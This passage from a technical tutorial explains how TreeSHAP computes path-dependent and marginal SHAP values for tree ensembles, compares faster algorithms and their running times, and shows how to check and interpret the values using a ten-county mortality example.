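Only the features on the path from the top of the tree to a leaf affect whether an observation reaches that leaf. Every other feature is a null player for that leaf, and Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that dropping null players leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged. This is because removing a null player from every order leaves all orders of the remaining players equally frequent, and each player still adds the same amount. A leaf six splits down therefore involves at most six features and 64 subsets, however many features the model has.

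### Path-dependent values

For each feature on the path to a leaf, the path-dependent algorithm uses two numbers. The share $z$ is the fraction of the training observations at the split that take the branch towards the leaf. The indicator $o$ is 1 if the observation being explained takes that branch and 0 otherwise. If the path splits on the same feature more than once, the algorithm multiplies that feature's shares together and does the same with its indicators.

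A known feature enters the calculation through $o$ and an unknown one through $z$. For a leaf with value $w$ and a set $P$ of $k$ features on its path, the contribution to feature $i$ is

$$w\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup\{i\})}z_j$$

Yang (2021) proves this form of the calculation in *Fast TreeSHAP*. The sum is a weighted average over all the ways the other features on the path can be known or unknown. With two features on the path, the other feature is either known or unknown, and each case gets a weight of one half.

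In the first ten-county tree, half of the training counties have high poverty. Of those, one in five has low smoking and the rest have high smoking. For the county with high poverty and high smoking, the three leaves contribute the following.

| Leaf | Poverty: $z$, $o$ | Smoking: $z$, $o$ | Contribution to poverty | Contribution to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5, 0 | not on the path | −0.5 × 60 = −30 | 0 |
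| 70 | 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 70 = 3.5 | −0.2 × 0.75 × 70 = −10.5 |
| 100 | 0.5, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 | 0.2 × 0.75 × 100 = 15 |
| Sum | | | 18.5 | 4.5 |

The middle factor in each product is the average of the other feature's factors when unknown and known. For poverty at the leaf of 100, smoking has a factor of 0.8 when unknown and 1 when known, so the average is 0.9.

The numbers for single leaves mean little on their own. The −30 in the first row arises because the leaf of 60 supplies 30 of the average prediction of 77 before poverty is known, and that 30 drops out once the county is known to be poor. The other leaves' contributions rise by more than 30 in total, so high poverty raises the prediction.

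The formula still contains a sum over subsets, which gets long on deep paths. If a path has 16 features, the sum for each feature covers 32,768 subsets of the other 15. But the Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs one total for each size. It keeps these totals in a list and updates the list as it moves down the tree.

The list starts at the top of the tree with a single 1, for the empty subset. When the path adds a feature, each existing subset produces two. Leaving the feature unknown multiplies the subset's total by $z$ and keeps its size, while making it known multiplies the total by $o$ and raises the size by one. On the path to the leaf of 100, adding poverty gives 0.5 for size zero and 1 for size one. Adding smoking then gives 0.4 for size zero, 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 for size one, and 1 for size two.

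At the leaf, the algorithm removes each feature from the list in turn, because a feature's contribution depends only on subsets of the other features. Removing poverty leaves 0.8 and 1, whose average is the 0.9 in the table. Removing smoking leaves 0.5 and 1, whose average is 0.75. The published code calls adding a feature EXTEND and removing one UNWIND, and multiplies in the Shapley weights as it goes. When a path splits on a feature for the second time, the code also uses UNWIND to remove the old numbers before adding the combined ones.

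With trees of depth $D$, the algorithm removes up to $D$ features at every leaf, and each removal runs through a list of up to $D$ entries. For $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, this takes about $TLD^2$ steps per observation, while listing all subsets of $M$ features takes about $TLM2^M$. With 20 features and 500 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is 1.2 million steps compared with 670 billion. The developers checked the code by comparing its results with those from full enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

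### Marginal values

For marginal values, the algorithm compares the observation with one background observation at a time. At each split on the way to a leaf, either of the two may take the branch towards the leaf or turn off. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) reduce the calculation to four rules, which are easiest to state for one feature on the path:

- If only the observation takes the branch, the prediction can reach the leaf only when the feature is known.
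- If only the background observation takes it, the prediction can reach the leaf only when the feature is unknown.
- If both take it, the feature makes no difference.
- If neither takes it, the prediction never reaches the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.

Suppose $a$ features have to be known and $b$ have to be unknown. A leaf with value $w$ then contributes

$$\frac{w}{a\binom{a+b}{a}}\ \text{ to each feature that must be known,}\qquad -\frac{w}{b\binom{a+b}{b}}\ \text{ to each that must be unknown.}$$

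The prediction reaches the leaf when the last of the $a$ features becomes known, provided that none of the $b$ features is known yet, and that last feature receives $w$. The prediction then leaves the leaf when the first of the $b$ features becomes known, and that feature receives $-w$. Each fraction in the formula is the share of all orders of the features in which a given feature moves the prediction into or out of the leaf.

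For the example county and a background county with low poverty and low smoking, the tree reaches the leaf of 60 only when poverty is unknown, so that leaf contributes −60 to poverty. It reaches the leaf of 70 when poverty is known and smoking is unknown, so that leaf contributes 35 to poverty and −35 to smoking. It reaches the leaf of 100 when both are known, so that leaf contributes 50 to each. The totals are 25 for poverty and 15 for smoking, matching the earlier comparison of single counties. Averaging over all ten background counties gives 14 for poverty and 9 for smoking.

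TreeExplainer's original algorithm for marginal values repeats this for every background observation, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the background. *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200 background observations for its results. But a leaf's contribution is the same for all background counties that take the same branches on the path to it, so those counties can share one calculation. PLTreeSHAP, which Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023, and Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF both use this. WOODELF counts how many background observations show each pattern of branches, calculates the contributions for every pair of patterns, and looks up the result for each observation.

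At the leaf of 100, the ten background counties fall into four patterns. The same table covers the path-dependent rule, which differs only in the frequencies.

| Background pattern | Actual share | Path-dependent share | Contribution to poverty | Contribution to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High poverty, high smoking | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| High poverty, low smoking | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
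| Low poverty, high smoking | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Low poverty, low smoking | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 50 | 50 |

Weighting the contributions by the actual shares gives 30 for each feature, and weighting them by the path-dependent shares gives 45 for poverty and 15 for smoking, as before. The path-dependent rule applies the share of heavy smokers among poor counties, 0.8, to the low-poverty counties as well, where the true share is 0.2, so in effect it computes marginal values against a background distribution that does not match the data.

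Categorical features cause a problem for the marginal calculation when they are coded as several columns of zeros and ones, as researchers often do with a county's region. TreeSHAP then treats every column as a separate player, and the comparison counties can include one that lies in both the South and the West. Laberge and Pequignot extended the algorithm in 2022 so that the columns of one variable enter and leave together, which the SHAP package did not support at the time. The SHAP values of the separate columns add up to a total for region, but this total generally differs from the value region would get as a single player. The simplest remedy is a package that accepts region as one categorical feature. XGBoost has done this by default since version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*.

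### The Saabas shortcut

Before TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain one prediction of a tree ensemble was Saabas's shortcut, which gave fever and cough unequal credit in the earlier example. It uses only the order in which the splits occur on the observation's own path. For the example county, the average prediction rises from 77 to 94 at the poverty split and from 94 to 100 at the smoking split, so poverty gets 17 and smoking gets 6. The path-dependent values, which average over both orders, are 18.5 for poverty and 4.5 for smoking.

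As with fever, the shortcut tends to give too little credit to splits near the top of the tree. This bias is a particular problem because the top is where the training algorithm puts the splits that reduce the error most.

*Explainable AI for Trees* proves that the bias disappears in an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, because every feature order then occurs equally often, but no one fits such a model in practice. The SHAP package still offers the shortcut through the option `approximate=True`. A study that used this option did not compute SHAP values, and the documentation warns that the shortcut puts too much weight on the lower splits.

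### Faster and more accurate algorithms

Since 2018, researchers have developed several faster versions of TreeSHAP. In the table, $n$ is the number of observations to explain, $m$ the number of background observations, $T$ the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the depth. The entries omit constant factors.

| Algorithm | Year | Values | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
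| TreeSHAP | 2018 | path-dependent | $nTLD^2$ |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | 2021 | path-dependent | $nTLD + TL2^DD$ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 2022 | path-dependent | $nTLD$ |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | 2026 | path-dependent | $nTL$ |
| TreeSHAP with background data | 2019 | marginal | $nmTL$ |
| PLTreeSHAP | 2023 | marginal | $mTL + nT3^DD$ |
| WOODELF | 2025 | both | $mTL + nTLD + TL3^DD$ |
| WOODELF-HD | 2026 | both | $mTL + nTLD + TL2^DD^2$ |

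Algorithms that compute the same kind of SHAP value give the same results apart from rounding, so the choice among them affects only computing time and memory.

Yang's first improvement, Fast TreeSHAP v1, skips subsets that contain a feature on which the observation leaves the path, because their contribution is zero. The second version computes and stores all the sums that depend only on the tree, then looks them up for each observation. Yang timed both versions on random forests of 100 trees, explaining 10,000 observations on a single processor core. The times below, in seconds, are for a superconductor regression dataset with 81 features.

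| Maximum depth | Original TreeSHAP | Fast TreeSHAP v1 | Fast TreeSHAP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 90 | 60 | 36 |
| 12 | 1,067 | 663 | 384 |
| 16 | 3,776 | 2,342 | 1,988 |

The three sets of SHAP values differed by at most about 10⁻¹³ across all of Yang's datasets. Tree depth affected running time far more than the choice of algorithm did. The original algorithm took 1,500 times as long at depth 16 as at depth 4, while Fast TreeSHAP v2 was only 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as the original at any given depth.

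Linear TreeSHAP removes one factor of $D$ from the running time by treating the list of subset totals as a polynomial. For the leaf of 100, the totals 0.4, 1.3 and 1 are the coefficients of $(0.5+y)(0.8+y)=0.4+1.3y+y^2$. Multiplying a polynomial by $1+y$ is equivalent to adding a null player, which changes no SHAP value. The algorithm can therefore bring the polynomials of neighbouring leaves to the same length, add them, and do the slow final step once for the whole group.

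This saving reduces accuracy. Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, and recovering the coefficients means solving a system of equations that greatly magnifies rounding errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) measured errors up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. The original TreeSHAP has a milder form of the same weakness, because removing a feature from the list involves subtracting nearly equal numbers. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained progressively deeper trees on a set of images and found that the original TreeSHAP's results became unstable beyond depth 32.

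TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoid the problem by replacing orders with random times between 0 and 1 at which each feature becomes known. All orders are then equally likely, and at time $p$ each of the other features is already known with probability $p$. At the leaf of 100, smoking's average factor at time $p$ is $0.8(1-p)+p=0.8+0.2p$. Its average over all times is 0.9, so poverty gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, as before.

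Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, computes such an average from the polynomial's values at a few fixed times. Here a single time, $p=0.5$, gives exactly 0.9. Eight times give an exact answer on any path with up to 16 different features, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that on longer paths the remaining error disappeared in the rounding. For ordinary SHAP values, their calculation is the same as that of Li and colleagues, but they extended it to interactions of any order and wrote a fast implementation. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) also covers marginal values, and it sets the number of time points from an error limit that the user specifies.

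On twelve XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP ran between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. With 1,000 trees of depth 16 fitted to California housing data, computing the values for 1,000 observations took 7.7 seconds instead of 29. XGBoost adopted the method in version 3.3.0 in June 2026. The SHAP package's TreeExplainer calls XGBoost to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so users only need to update XGBoost to get the new algorithm.

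The speedups for marginal SHAP values are much larger. For a model with 100 trees of depth 6, Nadel and Wettenstein estimated that the SHAP package would need eight years to explain predictions for 3 million network connections against a background of 4.9 million. PLTreeSHAP took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds, or 16 seconds on a graphics processor.

WOODELF scales poorly with tree depth. Each feature on a path either must be known, must be unknown or makes no difference, so a path with $D$ features has $3^D$ combinations. That is 729 at depth 6 but 3.5 billion at depth 20. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) removes the third state by treating a feature that makes no difference as the sum of two cases, one where it must be known and one where it must be unknown. At the leaf of 100, for example, a background county with low poverty and high smoking gives 100 to poverty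 and 0 to smoking. The case where both must be known gives 50 to each, and the case where poverty must be known and smoking unknown gives 50 to poverty and −50 to smoking, which add up to the same values. Computing only these two cases for each feature reduces $3^D$ to $2^D$.

The algorithms were timed on 118,108 card transactions, using a LightGBM model with 100 trees and a background set of 472,432 transactions. The SHAP package's times were extrapolated from runs with a background set of ten rows.

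| Maximum depth | SHAP package | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimate) | 36 hours (estimate) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours |

### Deep forests and county data

Random forests usually take much longer to explain than boosted models because their trees are deeper. A boosted model adds up hundreds of small corrections, so its trees can be small. XGBoost limits trees to a depth of 6 by default, which allows at most 64 leaves. A forest averages its trees to even out their errors, so each tree can be as detailed as the data allow. By default, regression trees in scikit-learn, the most common Python package for forests, keep splitting as long as a leaf contains different outcomes.

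A sample drawn with replacement from 3,000 counties contains about 1,900 different ones, so such a tree can have up to 1,900 leaves, and paths of 20 splits are not unusual. By the formula $TLD^2$, 500 trees of this size take about 330 times as many steps per county as 500 boosted trees of depth 6. Some boosted models also have deep trees. LightGBM sets no depth limit by default and can extend one branch much further than the others. Wettenstein and colleagues cite a comparison of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was about 13.

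Limiting the depth, or requiring at least five or ten counties in every leaf, makes a forest's SHAP values much faster to compute. It also removes leaves that contain a single county, like the leaf of 70 in the example. Marginal values can depend heavily on such leaves. But it changes the model, so the researcher should compare the prediction errors of both versions on held-out counties before choosing the smaller one.

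Computing path-dependent values for county data is rarely difficult, even without such limits. Yang's running times grow in proportion to the number of observations and almost in proportion to the number of trees. If those times are scaled to 3,000 counties and 500 trees, the original algorithm would take a little over two minutes at depth 8 and about an hour and a half at depth 16. The depth-16 estimate is probably too high, because Yang's dataset had 21,263 rows and could support bigger trees than 3,000 counties can.

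Computing marginal values with the full data as background is also feasible. Explaining 3,000 counties against all 3,000 requires 9 million comparisons per tree, whereas the card transactions in the last table required 56 billion. Scaling down the 33 days for depth 6 gives about 8 minutes for 100 trees, and scaling down the 97 days for depth 12 gives about 23 minutes. Nadel and Wettenstein estimated 10 days instead of 33 for the SHAP package, with the same transactions and an XGBoost model, which would put the time at depth 6 closer to 2 minutes. Computing time is therefore no reason for a county study to use the package's default of 100 background rows.

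The United States has about 84,000 census tracts, so explaining each one with all of them as background takes about 7 billion comparisons per tree. At the same rates, the SHAP package would need between one and four days for 100 trees of depth 6. WOODELF becomes worth installing at this size because its running time grows linearly with the number of tracts, not quadratically.

### Checks before using the values

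The first check is that each observation's SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's prediction. For a regression model in Python, `shap_values.sum(axis=1) + explainer.expected_value - model.predict(X)` should be close to zero in every row. TreeExplainer runs a similar check automatically, but only when it explains the raw output of the trees. XGBoost returns its contributions as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so for a prediction of 100 deaths a gap of 0.0001 is rounding, but a gap of 2 deaths is an error.

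This check finds mistakes in the data or the units, but values can pass it without being the intended ones. For the example county, the marginal, conditional, path-dependent and Saabas values all add up to 23. Values from a poorly chosen sample of 100 background counties also add up, because their baseline shifts with the sample. To find out which values the software computed, the researcher has to look at the settings.

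When the sum does not match the prediction, the two are often on different scales. TreeExplainer explains the raw output of the trees by default, which is not always what `predict` returns. Models for death counts often predict the logarithm of the rate, as do models fit to log-transformed rates, so their SHAP values are in log units. Suppose the ten-county tree predicted the logarithms of 60, 70 and 100. The baseline would be the average logarithm, which corresponds to 74.7 deaths instead of 77. The marginal values for the example county would be 0.184 for poverty and 0.107 for smoking.

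On this scale, the contributions multiply. Since exp(0.184) = 1.20 and exp(0.107) = 1.11, the prediction of 100 is 74.7 × 1.20 × 1.11, apart from rounding. Researchers can report that poverty raises the county's predicted rate by 20 percent compared with the baseline, but not that it adds a fixed number of deaths, because that number depends on the order of multiplication.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person has health insurance, the raw output of XGBoost and LightGBM is in log-odds. A contribution of +0.5 on this scale raises a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent but one of 5 percent only to 8 percent. A scikit-learn forest predicts probabilities directly, and TreeExplainer returns two sets of SHAP values for it, one for each outcome, so using the wrong set reverses every sign.

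TreeExplainer can also explain the predicted probabilities of a boosted model, with the option `model_output="probability"`, but only for marginal values. Because the logistic function is not linear, the software cannot add up exact results from separate trees. It instead compares the observation with each background observation in turn and rescales the raw contributions so that they add up to the difference in probability. The totals are correct, but the split between the features only approximates the Shapley values for the probability.

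According to the SHAP documentation, the contributions and the predictions must also refer to the same observations in the same order. This goes wrong when a researcher computes SHAP values and then sorts the table, drops counties with missing data or merges in other columns. Reordering the rows does not change the averages over all counties, so a ranking of the features looks normal while a map shows contributions in the wrong counties. It is safest to store each county's identification code with its SHAP values and match on that code. The codes should be text, because many programs read the Alabama county code 01001 as the number 1001, and the match then fails for every state whose code begins with zero.

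## Reading the contributions of one observation

For the county with high poverty and high smoking, the marginal SHAP value of smoking is 9. Researchers would usually report this as "smoking contributed 9 deaths per 100,000 to the county's prediction". This means that if the county's two features become known in random order, and any feature still unknown takes its values from the ten background counties, then learning that smoking is high raises the tree's prediction by 9 deaths per 100,000 on average.

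### The waterfall plot

A waterfall plot is the usual way to show a single prediction. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* tutorial, the plot starts with the baseline at the bottom, and each row above it moves the total up (a red bar) or down (a blue bar) until the top row reaches the prediction. The features with the largest SHAP values are at the top. The rows for the example county are as follows.

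| Row, from the top | Bar | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty = high | +14, red | 86 | 100 |
| Smoking = high | +9, red | 77 | 86 |

The 86 in the middle is a running total, not the average prediction for any set of known features. When only smoking is known, the average prediction is 80. The bars are sorted by size, not by the order in which the tree uses the features or in which anything happened to the county.

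The plot has ten rows by default. With 30 features, it shows the nine largest contributions and combines the other 21 into one bar, where positive and negative contributions can cancel. Raising `max_display` shows more rows.

*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) prints the same information as a table for one prediction of a flood insurance model. The baseline is 0.3175, the ten largest contributions bring the total to 0.3907, and the prediction is 0.3996. The features left out add a combined 0.0089, which is more than each of three of the ten listed contributions.

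That table also shows how a variable's contribution is split when its categories have separate columns. The largest single contribution is −0.0407, for one basement category, but another basement category contributes +0.0183, so the two listed rows add up to −0.0224. Two causes of damage add up to +0.0401. A reader who looks only at the longest bar would think the basement matters most, although the cause of damage moves the prediction almost twice as far.

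### Changing a feature

For the example county, lowering poverty alone cuts the tree's prediction by 40, not 14. Lowering smoking alone cuts it from 100 to 70, a drop of 30, not 9.

The two drops add up to 70, but the prediction cannot fall by more than 40, because 60 is the lowest value in the tree. Either change alone removes the 30 extra deaths that the tree predicts for poor counties with many smokers, so adding the drops counts those deaths twice. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they generally cannot also equal the effects of changing one variable at a time.

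*Shapley Sets* (2023) has an example with three independent features, each with a mean of 0, and the model $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$. For an observation where all three equal 1, the prediction is 3 and each feature contributes 1. But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, while setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 2.

Even without interactions, a SHAP value is not the effect of a one-unit change. In the linear model for the ten counties, smoking has a coefficient of 15 but a contribution of 7.5, because the contribution is measured relative to an average county, halfway between low and high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports finding published papers that nevertheless describe a SHAP value as the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit.

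A tree has no useful slope. Suppose the tree treats smoking rates above 20 percent as high, and the county's rate is 24 percent. Cutting the rate to 21 percent would leave the prediction unchanged, while cutting it to 19 percent would lower the prediction by 30. Dividing smoking's contribution of 9 by some number of percentage points would not give either result.

The sign of a contribution can also mislead readers about how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. Suppose a tree uses only population density and predicts 60 deaths at low density, 90 at medium density and 75 at high density, with a third of the counties in each group. The baseline is 75. In a medium-density county, density contributes +15, yet raising it to high would lower the prediction by 15. In a high-density county, density contributes 0, yet lowering it to medium would raise the prediction by 15.

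Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, someone who sees only the SHAP values may do no better than guessing whether raising a feature raises or lowers the prediction. They also trained ten neural networks on each real dataset they tested and moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. Inferring the direction of the change from SHAP values was again close to random guessing. The proof assumes models that can take any piecewise linear shape, and the experiments used no trees, so neither gives an error rate for a boosted model of county data, although the density example shows that the problem exists for trees.

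In the SHAP tutorial's boosted model of census incomes, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of earning over $50,000. A plot of many people shows that small gains lower the prediction more than no gain does. It would be wrong to conclude from the one person's result that a larger gain lowers the chance further.

Changing a feature and running the model again shows what happens to the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and the *Shapley Values* chapter advises showing SHAP values together with a plot of one observation's prediction as a single feature varies. The drop from 100 to 70 still describes only the tree. Whether fewer people would die if fewer smoked is a causal question, which needs other evidence.

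### The prediction and the recorded death rate

SHAP values break down the predicted rate, which may be far from the recorded rate. Suppose the four counties with high poverty and high smoking recorded 70, 95, 105 and 130 deaths per 100,000. The tree predicts their average, 100, for all four, so their waterfall plots are identical.

The county with 130 deaths is 53 above the baseline. Poverty and smoking account for 23 of these, and the other 30 are the *residual*, the recorded rate minus the prediction. The residual is larger than the two contributions combined, but the plot has no bar for it. The county with 70 deaths is below the average of 77, but its plot has two red bars that seem to explain a high rate.

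A residual can come from a factor missing from the model, such as a hospital closure, or from chance. In a county of 5,000 people, one extra death raises the rate by 20 per 100,000. A report on a single county should therefore give the recorded rate next to the prediction. If the residual is larger than the contributions, the model mostly does not account for the county's high death rate.

### Counties and their residents

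Each row of the data is a county, so the 9 describes a county with many smokers. It does not mean that smokers in the county die more often than non-smokers, that smokers accounted for 9 of every 100 deaths there, or that a resident who smokes has an extra 9 in 100,000 chance of dying.

Suppose smokers and non-smokers died at the same rate within every county, but counties with many smokers also had worse hospitals. A tree model with no feature for hospital quality could still predict more deaths where smoking is high, and smoking would get a positive contribution there. The county data would look the same as if smoking had killed the smokers. Treating a pattern among groups as a pattern among their members is the *ecological fallacy*. SHAP values do not prevent it, so a claim about residents needs data on residents.

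### The same poverty, two contributions

In the tree, poverty's contribution depends on the county's smoking, just as smoking's depends on its poverty.

| Poverty | Smoking | Prediction | Poverty's contribution | Smoking's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 60 | −11 | −6 |
| low | high | 60 | −18.5 | +1.5 |
| high | low | 70 | +6.5 | −13.5 |
| high | high | 100 | +14 | +9 |

High poverty contributes 14 where smoking is high and 6.5 where it is low. Both figures are correct, and neither is the single "true" contribution of poverty. In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, fitted to data on 14,407 Americans, a systolic blood pressure of 180 likewise raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones.

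The third row also shows why expressing contributions as percentages is risky. For the county with high poverty and high smoking, one could say that smoking accounts for 39 percent of the difference from the baseline (9 out of 23). For the county with high poverty and low smoking, the difference is −7, and the same calculation gives 193 percent for smoking and −93 percent for poverty.

A feature is certain to contribute the same amount wherever it has the same value only if the model does not let it interact with other features. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved this for both marginal and path-dependent values. The difference between two observations' contributions then equals the change in the prediction from switching the feature from one observation's value to the other's, so the reading that fails for the ten-county tree is correct.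 In XGBoost, a researcher can prevent interactions for all features by limiting every tree to one split, or for selected features by using interaction constraints. The model may lose some accuracy, but this can be worth trying for a feature at the centre of a study.

### Main effects and interactions

To see where the 14 and the 6.5 come from, one can separate what each feature adds by itself from what the two add together. For the county with high poverty and high smoking, poverty alone adds 8 to the baseline and smoking alone adds 3, which would give a prediction of 77 + 8 + 3 = 88. The remaining 12 in the model's prediction comes from the two together.

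Liu and colleagues give the general rule. Every set of features $S$ gets a part

$$m_S=\sum_{U\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|U|}\,v(U)$$

which is the prediction when $S$ is known minus everything already assigned to smaller sets. For a pair, this is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$, here 100 − 85 − 80 + 77 = 12. The parts of all the sets add up to the prediction, and a feature's SHAP value is

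$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m_S}{|S|}$$

A feature's SHAP value is the sum of its own part, half of each part it shares with one other feature, a third of each part it shares with two others, and so on. Poverty gets 8 + 6 = 14 and smoking gets 3 + 6 = 9. In the county with high poverty and low smoking, poverty alone still adds 8, but the joint part is 70 − 85 − 65 + 77 = −3, so poverty gets 8 − 1.5 = 6.5.

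The equal split is a convention that follows from the symmetry condition. Nothing in the tree shows that poverty should get 6 of the 12. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, 33 people divided up simple sickness scores and agreed with the Shapley values, but fever and cough also played identical roles, so their answers do not show how people would divide an interaction between unequal features. *Shapley Sets* proposes giving interacting features one joint value instead of dividing the interaction. In the ten-county tree, poverty and smoking together would get 23, which is correct but not very informative.

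The parts of a SHAP value can also cancel out. In a numerical example from Liu and colleagues, the baseline is 5, the first feature alone gives 10, the second alone gives 3 and both give 12. The second feature's own part is −2 and the joint part is 4, half of which goes to each feature, so the second feature's SHAP value is −2 + 2 = 0. A waterfall plot would show no bar for it, although it lowers the prediction on its own and raises it through the joint part.

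Software reports this breakdown as *SHAP interaction values*, one matrix per observation. For features $i$ and $j$, the entry defined in *Explainable AI for Trees* is a weighted sum over all sets $S$ that contain neither of the two:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{2(M-1)}\sum_{S}\binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})+v(S)-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The bracket is the interaction of the two features when the features in $S$ are already known, and the 2 in the denominator splits it equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Each diagonal entry is what remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interactions with the other features.

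| | Poverty | Smoking | Row sum (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Smoking | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The whole interaction is the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, 6 + 6 = 12, so a researcher who reports only one of them will understate it by half.

In the mortality model, the interaction values for sex and age show that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is largest at about age 60. The ordinary SHAP values for sex do not show this clearly, because being male raises the predicted risk at every age. The algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* repeats the SHAP calculation for each feature, so with 30 features the matrix of interaction values takes roughly 30 times as long to compute as the SHAP values.

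SHAP's documentation calls the diagonal entries main effects, but they equal the parts $m_{\{i\}}$ only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Suppose a prediction stays at the baseline until three features are all known and then rises by 12. Each SHAP value is 4, each off-diagonal entry is 3 and each diagonal entry is −2. The −2 looks like a protective effect, although the feature has no effect alone. Only trees with three or more splits on some path can produce this, and most ensembles contain such trees.

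The size of an interaction also depends on the value function, even more than the SHAP values do.

| Value function | Poverty alone | Smoking alone | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, poverty split first | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Path-dependent, smoking split first | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Conditional | 17 | 15 | −9 |

All four rows describe the same predictions. Under the conditional rule, the joint part is negative because poverty and smoking carry overlapping information, so learning the second adds less than learning it alone. When the tree splits on smoking first, the path-dependent rule gives an interaction of zero, even though smoking changes the tree's prediction only in poor counties. The marginal row is the relevant one for questions about how the model combines two features. Liu and colleagues provide an R package, `glex`, that computes its parts.

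### Logged rates and counts

In the logged version of the ten-county tree, exponentiating a SHAP value gives the factor by which it multiplies the prediction on the original scale. Poverty's SHAP value of 0.184 becomes a factor of 1.20, and smoking's 0.107 becomes 1.11. *X-SHAP* (2020) defines contributions directly as factors. A factor above 1 raises the prediction, a factor below 1 lowers it, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

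Percentages calculated from the factors cannot be added. Poverty raises the prediction by 20 percent and smoking by 11 percent, but together they raise it by 34 percent. The percentages are also not symmetric, because a contribution of 0.184 raises the prediction by 20 percent while a contribution of −0.184 lowers it by 17 percent.

Two features can interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose a model predicts 60 deaths where poverty and smoking are both low, 90 where only poverty is high, 80 where only smoking is high and 120 where both are high. The features interact on the scale of deaths, because high poverty adds 30 deaths where smoking is low and 40 where it is high. They do not interact on the log scale, because high poverty multiplies the predicted number of deaths by 1.5 in both cases. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore state the scale.

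The meaning of a prediction converted back from the log scale also depends on how the logarithm entered the model. If the researcher took logs of the death rates before training with squared error, the model estimates the average log rate, and converting this back usually gives a number below the average rate. If the model has a log link, as boosted Poisson and gamma models do, converting its output back gives an estimate of the average itself. Mayer fitted a gamma model with a log link and no interactions to synthetic data on 82,017 workers' compensation claims. With everything else fixed, being female raised the log of the expected claim by 0.32, which means the expected claim was 38 percent higher.

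Many researchers add 1 to counts before taking the logarithm because some counts are zero. *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Visitation to Natural Spaces* (2026) does this for monthly numbers of visitors to natural spaces in the UK, and interprets the SHAP values on the log scale. A contribution of 0.405 to $\log(y+1)$ multiplies $y+1$ by 1.5. This raises a prediction of 3,000 visitors by 50 percent, but it raises a prediction of 3 to 5, an increase of 67 percent. For small counts, stating the prediction before and after the contribution is better than giving a percentage.

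### Wording for a report

For the county with high poverty and high smoking and a recorded rate of 130, a correct description would be:

> The model predicts 100 deaths per 100,000 for this county, 23 more than its average prediction for the ten comparison counties. High poverty contributes 14 of the 23 and high smoking contributes 9 (marginal SHAP values). The county recorded 130 deaths per 100,000, 30 more than predicted.

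If the model predicts logged rates, the second sentence has to change:

> The model predicts 100 deaths per 100,000 for this county, 1.34 times its baseline of 74.7. High poverty multiplies the prediction by 1.20 and high smoking by 1.11.

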